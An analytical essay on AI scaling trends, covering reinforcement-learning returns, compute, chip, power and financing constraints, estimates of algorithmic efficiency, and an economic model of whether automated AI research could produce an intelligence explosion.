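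OpenAI published two charts with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. They plot accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for reasoning. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out from the tick marks that both are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart, which also covers o3, is consistent with that estimate, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

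The returns are logarithmic, in that each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of percentage points. As Ord notes, the straight lines are presumably the middle of S-curves. Odds, unlike percentages, have no upper limit. Going from 20 to 80 per cent raises the odds of a right answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. Ten times the reasoning therefore quadruples the odds, and ten times the reinforcement learning doubles them. On this scale, both are power laws, with exponents of about 0.6 and 0.3. Returns still diminish, but less severely than the description "exponentially more compute for linear gains" suggests. These exponents come from one kind of mathematics problem, so they aren't comparable with the exponent of 0.05 for loss on web text.

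Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times the training compute. Earlier work suggested that 1,000 times more inference compute could substitute for a hundredfold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would need about 1,000,000 times as much compute. This estimate multiplies several rough ratios, so the true figure could easily be a hundred times smaller or larger. Even a 10,000-fold increase would be much larger than the hundredfold increase needed with pretraining.

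Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless an efficient use of compute at first, because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent. Ord estimated that this improved the model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long, which would triple the compute needed for every answer. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, the next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and each later one would multiply it by almost ten.

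Khatri and colleagues published more detailed curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that the success rate follows an S-curve as compute increases, closely enough to predict the result of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from smaller runs. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, while many common adjustments only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Reinforcement learning therefore seems predictable, like pretraining, but once a developer reaches the top of one curve, more compute won't help much without a better method or harder problems.

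### Ord's forecast and what followed

In October 2025, Ord expected at most one more cheap jump in reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. Pretraining also seemed to have stalled, so he concluded that scaling compute would bring less progress than people had thought, which lengthened timelines. The preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, adds that most further gains from reinforcement learning would require models to reason for orders of magnitude longer, making them correspondingly more expensive to use.

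Progress hasn't slowed since, so a forecast that it would slow over the following year was wrong. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen in a straight line on its published scale since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, gaining 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The leading model in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. METR's time horizons have also been doubling faster than before.

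It is less clear that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining picked up again in early 2026, so one of his premises failed for a reason separate from reinforcement learning. Better algorithms may also have got more out of the same compute. Testing his claim would require knowing how much reinforcement learning the 2026 models received, and companies don't publish that.

The prediction that inference would matter more looks more accurate. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the raw computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's agents also used an enormous amount of inference to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Progress from more inference is less useful for a fast takeoff than the same progress from training. If an AI needs 100 times the inference compute to become good enough at research, a given stock of chips can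 run only a hundredth as many copies.

### Whether new curves rescue the old ones

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each have diminishing returns, yet together they produced steady progress. Suppose the first technique adds 8 points in its first year and half as much each year after that. If developers find an equally productive technique every year, the combined gain is 8 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 14 in the third, and it levels off at 16 points a year. If each new technique is half as productive as the last, the combined yearly gains are 8, 8, 6, 4 and 2.5 points, and they continue to shrink toward zero.

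Each technique has the same diminishing returns in both cases. The cases differ in how often new techniques arrive and how large their effects are, which depends on research. Three techniques in six or seven years are too few to estimate a trend, especially since the number of researchers and the funding for experiments rose throughout.

This history partly supports Walsh. He expected easy early gains followed by plateaus, with people making the advances in learning algorithms, and human researchers were the ones who turned to reinforcement learning when pretraining disappointed. But ability kept improving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while OpenAI's loss plateaued, so anyone who had treated the loss curve as the limit would have been wrong about the models of 2025.

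Proponents of fast takeoff also have reason for caution. They can always say afterwards that a new technique kept the trend going, but they can't know beforehand that another will turn up in time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the same difficulty with revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT, and growth slowed to a tripling in 2024 before coding agents set off another surge. Growth often consists of stacked S-curves, and nobody knows how many are left.

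### Chips, power and data

Some of the growth in training compute came from longer runs, and that source is nearly exhausted. Leading runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and it expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and other sources of growth continued at the same rate, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

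Leading developers can buy more chips most easily while they use only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, up from 100,000 two years earlier. If the two companies started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and around 80 per cent after five.

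After that, the leaders could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Even doubling it each year would take it past $100 trillion, about the size of today's world economy, within seven years. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this rate can't continue unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. But it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

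According to Epoch AI, factories in 2025 were also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors together. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024.

Power is mainly a construction problem. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the additional capacity would cost nearly $400 billion at that price, though cloud companies would pay much of it and recover it through rent. Sites with a large grid connection and the necessary permits are hard to find. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by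 $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

Growth in training data is harder to estimate. Under the Chinchilla recipe, text should grow with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year, far faster than people write new text. A pretraining run with Grok 4's total compute would need about 40 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as Chinchilla used. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because a model generates its own attempts, and developers also generate artificial text, but both methods require more compute.

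### Whether revenue can pay for it

So far, investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an Anthropic building programme announced when the company's annual revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lenders had some protection. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while investors without the promise, who also rank lower for repayment, get 8.5 per cent.

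Epoch AI takes this as a sign that finance won't be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for loans of this size. However, the companies that guarantee the debt also depend on the AI boom, so they might be weakest when lenders need them. The largest data-centre owners are running out of spare cash too. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

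Whether lenders keep lending depends on sales, which have grown very fast. Estimates by You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated to a full year, at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. In the simplest form of the loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. Ord's essay for Forethought pointed out that financial returns could grow faster than spending even if every technical measure of quality grew much more slowly. If so, a company could pay for each training run with the profits from the last one until it reached a physical limit.

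The accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public are the best available check on whether revenue covers the cost of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by 47 per cent over the quarter, after rising by 144 per cent in the quarter before. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, following its first operating profit. It mainly blamed the high price of compute rented at short notice, but it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Revenue therefore roughly covered the current cost of compute, although price cuts had reduced its growth by about $600 million.

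Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. Revenue growth of 47 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, would reach that level in about a year. If demand for coding agents is close to saturation, the company could have trouble paying.

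Even in the good case, growth has to slow unless the economy changes. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would approach the size of the current world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to illustrate the present pace, not as a forecast. A training budget that stopped growing would still buy about 49 per cent more compute each year as chips improve. On the 2020 curve, that would lower the loss by 2 per cent a year, compared with almost 8 per cent at the recent pace of compute growth, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

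## How fast algorithms improve, and whether that is slowing

The critics didn't expect much from better algorithms. Chollet wrote in 2012 that algorithms had become only a few times better since 1960, and Walsh thought every improvement to learning algorithms had taken hard work. The most common estimate since then is that the efficiency of training language models triples every year. But nobody can observe efficiency directly, and published estimates range from almost no improvement to a 60-fold gain each year.

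### Two ways to estimate efficiency

The simpler method is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an early example from image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

Algorithmic progress in language models is usually measured against GPT-2. The time needed to match its loss has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use this as a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, but training time only measures algorithms if the hardware stays the same. Willison (2026) quotes a similar comparison, in dollars, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by January 2026 Karpathy could match its score on a set of 22 tests for $73. The cost therefore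 also fell about 2.5-fold a year, but partly because computing became cheaper. If chip performance per dollar had improved by 49 per cent a year throughout, as it has since 2023, hardware would explain a 16-fold fall in cost. Algorithms would explain the remaining 37-fold, or only about 1.7-fold a year.

The other method is to estimate how much of the improvement extra compute can explain and credit algorithms with the rest, much as economists estimate productivity. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, did this for models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, the study used more than 200 evaluations and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

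This method can't easily separate the effects of compute and algorithms, because newer models usually use both more compute and better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this would reduce the estimated total gain by a factor of about ten.

Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their later work on joining benchmarks. They looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 on their scale. Among the leading models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.30 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability about as much as using six times the compute.

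The estimates are very uncertain, with a full range of 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean no progress. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold gain a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The second figure is higher because compute seemed to help the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 is so different, and they are more suspicious of its result.

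MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year, based on a line drawn through the models that used the least compute to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. But a developer that is behind may be able to catch up more easily by training on a stronger model's answers, which saves compute without giving the leader a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues left out models trained this way, because their training compute doesn't include the work that went into the stronger model.

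### Why prices fall faster

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

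Developers pay for training once, but every answer the model gives also costs money. They can make answers cheaper by spending more on training. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.6 times as much text. Training then takes 30 per cent more compute, but each answer takes half as much. Judged by training compute alone, the smaller model would seem less efficient.

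Prices also reflect the cost of chips and the profit that companies add. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering the companies' losses. If that share has grown, prices have fallen faster than costs.

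*The Price of Progress* (2025), also from a team led by Gundlach, tried to remove some of these effects. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looked only at open models, where competition should keep profits low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3-fold a year from algorithms.

That is very close to the 2024 estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the two estimates with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and notes that the three agree well, before arguing that the training figures are wrong. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one estimate is for training models and another is for running them, and there is no particular reason to expect the two to improve at the same pace.

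### Adding algorithms to compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the Forethought essay, Ord used fourfold annual growth in physical compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. At that rate, the loss on the 2020 curve halves in 5.6 years, compared with ten years from growth in physical compute alone.

The two factors multiply, so we use logarithms to measure each one's share of the growth in effective compute. Algorithms then account for 44 per cent, but this share depends heavily on which estimate we use. The table adds the newer figure of fivefold growth in training compute, the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, and a tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

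| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from algorithms | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 44 per cent | 5.6 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 41 per cent | 5.1 |
| 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 53 per cent | – |
| 5 times | 10 times | 50 times | 59 per cent | – |

The last two rows have no figure for loss because those estimates also count improvements in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. Since the estimates cover different stages, it is risky to conclude that algorithmic progress has sped up from threefold to sixfold or tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of only 3.5-fold for all of training, and warn that outsiders know little about the compute behind models released since 2024.

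### Lower costs on the same curve

Ord accepted that efficiency had been tripling each year but didn't think this made the scaling laws any less discouraging. On Ord's measure of accuracy, 1/loss, the compute needed to reach an accuracy *a* is *k* × *a*²⁰. A year of algorithmic progress divides *k* by three but leaves the exponent at 20, so doubling accuracy still multiplies the compute needed by 2²⁰, or about a million. Ord compared this to repeatedly tripling the speed of an algorithm that takes exponential time, which computer scientists wouldn't consider great progress.

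The comparison is fair for a single improvement, but a constant that falls threefold every year is more useful than the word suggests. Lu worked out what repeated gains do for a developer whose physical budget never grows. If efficiency doubles *β* times a year, the total compute available after *t* years, relative to the first year's budget, is

1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2)

Lu's measure of efficiency includes better hardware, but the formula works for gains from any source. Without efficiency gains, ten more years at the same annual budget raise total compute to 11 times its starting level. If all of that compute goes into one model, the loss above the floor falls by 35 per cent, using the corrected Chinchilla exponent. If efficiency instead doubles every eight months, the same budget raises total compute to about 31,500 times its starting level, and the loss above the floor falls by 84 per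 cent with the same exponent. Lu concluded that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency, so people have to keep finding ways to improve it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Lu's calculation, like most estimates of efficiency, assumes that a better algorithm helps as much on a small budget as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption is probably wrong.

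The researchers trained small language models and removed modern components one at a time to measure how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped: multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over older models, but a model with all the components was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes the researchers couldn't test, the total was less than 100-fold. The 2024 study had found about 22,000-fold for the same period.

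Most of the missing progress seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Leading language models were usually LSTMs until about 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look at all the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes. To reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with compute.

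They extended these curves to estimate the gains for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023. Switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, switching from the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's gave 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two switches, which matter more at larger scale, make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given.

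Ord was right about most algorithmic progress. The early and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, so years of refinements had only lowered the constant. But the transformer did change the exponent. The 2020 scaling laws don't show this because Kaplan and colleagues fitted them mainly to transformers.

The result also fits poorly with Hanson's experience that the choice of overall architecture never made a huge difference, though that might well have seemed true with the small compute budgets of earlier decades.

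These figures rely heavily on extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than half a per cent as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. The gap might also narrow if researchers spent years tuning LSTMs, as they have with transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. The overall pattern is therefore more believable than the factor of 352.

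### What happens if compute stops growing

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm we compare it with. Suppose developers stop inventing anything and train the same modern transformer with about four times as much compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two, so measured progress is zero. If we attribute to algorithms all the improvement that added compute doesn't explain, we could therefore infer rapid research progress in years when nobody discovered anything.

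Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then stop if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until compute grows. If compute then doubles to 20 units, capability rises to 400.

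Fixed compute could also make good algorithms harder to find. An idea that works very well at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, and some might even make small models worse. A company that can't do large training runs might therefore never discover that these ideas work.

This supports the critics who imagined an AI improving itself on fixed hardware. If such an AI had to rely on the kind of progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured, it would soon have only small refinements left to make.

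Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that companies may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were looking for them. While compute was growing several-fold a year, companies had little reason to work on methods for small amounts of compute. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to, and academic researchers with few chips already do this to some extent. The reply is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods there are to find. We can't learn this from the LSTM comparison, because it covers only the algorithms that people developed.

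### Progress per researcher

The critics claimed more generally that each researcher would achieve less as the easy discoveries ran out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measured this by dividing the yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers, and we can do the same for AI.

According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Efficiency, on the most common estimate, kept growing about threefold a year. If the number of researchers grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept its pace, each researcher's contribution to that pace fell by 60 per cent a year. At that rate, research productivity in AI would fall 18-fold in a little over three years, a decline that took about four decades in chips.

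That is partly because AI companies hired so quickly and efficiency also grew much faster than chip density ever did. A fairer comparison is how much more work each doubling takes than the one before. Efficiency that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months, so each doubling took about 1.8 times as much work as the last, compared with about 1.15 times in chips. Ideas therefore seem to be getting harder to find in AI, and at a faster rate than in chips.

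The figure is very uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, each doubling took only 1.3 times as much work as the last. Total staff also includes salespeople, lawyers and people who work on products, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly or more quickly than the total. Output per person can also fall even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, or that the most valuable research may be hard to divide among them. A company that doubles its staff every year also has many new people to train.

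The NanoGPT speedrun, a small competition, shows algorithmic progress more clearly because the task and hardware stay the same. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) finds such contests useful because their public history gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into each improvement. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, also values the full record of how each winning entry worked.

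According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun started at 45 minutes in early 2024, and contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, nearly four doublings of speed. The record then hardly moved until July, before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, about a third of a doubling. METR (2026) estimated from the contestants' accounts of their work that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. At that price, the next doubling would cost about $170,000, and probably more, since the price should keep rising.

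This looks like what Walsh and Chollet described, with easy gains first and then a plateau. But the later 20 per cent improvement shows that progress can resume after a six-month plateau. The contest is also a harder test than real research in some ways. Its rules keep the model small, so contestants can't benefit from ideas that work only at large scale. Nor can they move on to a new problem when gains on the old one run out, as AI companies did when they turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although it made the models more expensive to use.

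### Progress per dollar

Progress per dollar has fallen at the frontier, even though older abilities have become cheaper. Last year's performance now costs one-thirteenth of what it did a year ago. At the frontier, Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while yearly spending on compute has tripled at OpenAI and quadrupled at Anthropic, so each new point has cost about 8 to 10 per cent more than the one before.

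Ord thought that progress per dollar was probably getting worse on most measures, and on this one it clearly is. But the size of an index point is arbitrary. If one point made a model 10 per cent more valuable, the value of each year's progress would grow about as fast as the spending. The figures support the critics' view that each step costs more. They don't show whether the steps are still worth the money, or how much each step helps with the next.

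### Inputs that rose together

It is hard to tell from the record which inputs made the algorithms better, because the inputs all grew at about the same time and at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues use roughly threefold annual growth for staff, companies' experimental compute, and efficiency.

Threefold growth in staff would explain threefold growth in efficiency if researchers' ideas drive progress and experiments are a minor expense. Threefold growth in experiments would explain it equally well if good ideas are plentiful and progress depends on having enough chips to test them. Some of the gain may not have required more staff or more experiments, because Gundlach and colleagues found that larger training runs made existing algorithms look better.

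These explanations imply the same past progress but different progress once AI starts doing the research. If a company had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, progress would speed up a great deal under the first explanation and hardly at all under the second. Neither the critics nor Good made this distinction.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the effects of labour and experiments using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The best test would be for a company to give randomly chosen teams more people or more chips and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper test, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

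## When the research feedback loop overcomes diminishing returns

Going by staff numbers, each doubling of AI's algorithmic efficiency has recently taken about 1.8 times as much work as the one before. Human researchers can maintain the pace only if companies keep hiring. A workforce of AI systems that doubled whenever efficiency doubled would complete each doubling faster than the last. Whether real AI systems could do this depends on a few quantities in an equation that economists had already written for human research.

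### The research equation

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *I*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *I* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much the rate of progress increases with research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

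The exponent β describes how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better. If we divide both sides by *A*, the left side is the percentage growth rate and the right side is θ × *I*^λ × *A*^(−β). If the staff stays the same, a doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate when β is 1 and leaves it unchanged when β is 0.

With human researchers, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if *I*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. Each doubling of effort then supports λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research effort, *r*. If AI companies' staff grew 2.5-fold a year while efficiency tripled, *r* was about 1.2. The chip industry, where each doubling took about 15 per cent more work than the last, had an *r* of about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the same figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022,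 with the caveat that it may be somewhat too high.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is *C* × *A*. The equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, or equivalently *r* is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. An argument that ideas get harder to find therefore counts against an explosion only if it shows that β exceeds λ, not just that β is positive.

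In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Like λ/β, this exponent is greater than 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two numbers usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

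### Two cases worked through

Progress could jump when AI first takes over all the research, before any feedback begins. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as today's models. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands. Forethought guesses that software would then double in efficiency every month or two, compared with about every six months in early 2025.

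The table starts with a doubling in one month and assumes that λ is 1. It shows how many days each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | Total improvement | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 times | 41 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 times | 55 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 times | 74 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 times | 100 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 times | 134 | 11 |

With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much work as the last. The workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. With an *r* of 1.4, each doubling needs only 1.64 times as much work as the last and takes 18 per cent less time. The first six doublings then take less than four months, and all later ones, however many there are, would fit into another 52 days. No real process could do that, so the equation must stop applying before then.

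The slowing case is also fast at first, with software becoming 32 times as efficient in ten months. That is comparable to the recent yearly growth in effective compute from chips and algorithms combined. A fast takeoff could therefore happen with *r* below 1 if the initial jump were large enough and the slowdown came late enough.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. Forethought's guess about the initial jump suggests that λ may be well below 1. If a hundred times as much research labour makes progress only about six times as fast, λ is roughly 0.4. With an *r* of 1.4, each doubling would then take 92 per cent as long as the last instead of 82 per cent. Progress would still accelerate, but the whole sequence of doublings would take about 13 months instead of five and a half.

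### Where the scaling exponent enters

The exponent of 0.05 that relates loss to compute doesn't appear in these equations. It matters only if research depends on how good each AI is, not just on how many there are.

Suppose a company always runs the same number of AI researchers and uses every efficiency gain to train a better model, and that a model's research productivity depends only on its loss. Each doubling of efficiency doubles effective compute, which lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent on the 2020 curve. If λ equals β, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or growth will slow. Each 3.4 per cent cut in loss would therefore have to double the model's research productivity. Productivity would have to rise by 64 per cent if *r* were 1.4, and by 169 per cent if *r* were 0.7.

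The 3.4 per cent cut in loss that would have to double productivity looks small because it is measured on the total loss, including the floor. If we measure only the loss above the floor, the same doubling of effective compute cuts it by about 12 per cent, and the required gain in productivity is the same. Over a whole GPT generation, with 70 times the compute, research productivity would have to rise 70-fold. That might be easy when a model goes from nearly useless for research to fairly useful, and much harder afterwards, but we can't tell from the loss curve which case applies.

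Now suppose the company uses each efficiency gain to run more copies of the same model. The model's loss stays the same, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce. If λ equals β, the loop runs at a constant pace whether the scaling exponent is 0.05 or 0.5, because the calculation no longer includes the exponent.

Real companies would do some of both, and productivity depends on more than loss. But these extremes show that a steep power law can't rule out an intelligence explosion. More copies might sustain the loop even if loss didn't fall, or a small fall in loss might make each copy much more productive. The power law doesn't imply an explosion either. Loss could keep falling as the power law predicts while improvements to algorithms became too hard to find, or while lower loss did little for research.

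### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. The simplest method in *Estimating Idea Production* divides the first growth rate by the second. Between 1948 and 2014, for example, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an *r* of about 0.27.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the full equation to the same data and got about 0.25. But productivity and research effort had risen so closely together that the 66 yearly observations provided only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and β separately. The fit couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity. The estimate of *r* therefore depends on the assumption that the data include the right researchers.

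Their study of chess uses updates to the open-source program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They converted Elo ratings into efficiency, treating a gain of 100 points as equivalent to running the program about twice as fast. Even on this scale, where progress is exponential, the estimate of *r* is only about 0.83, so the chess result still gives Felten some support.

The table compares this with other software. Forethought reports the middle four estimates, which also come from Epoch AI. Tadepalli reports the language model estimate, which is by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The ranges don't all have the same confidence level.

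| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

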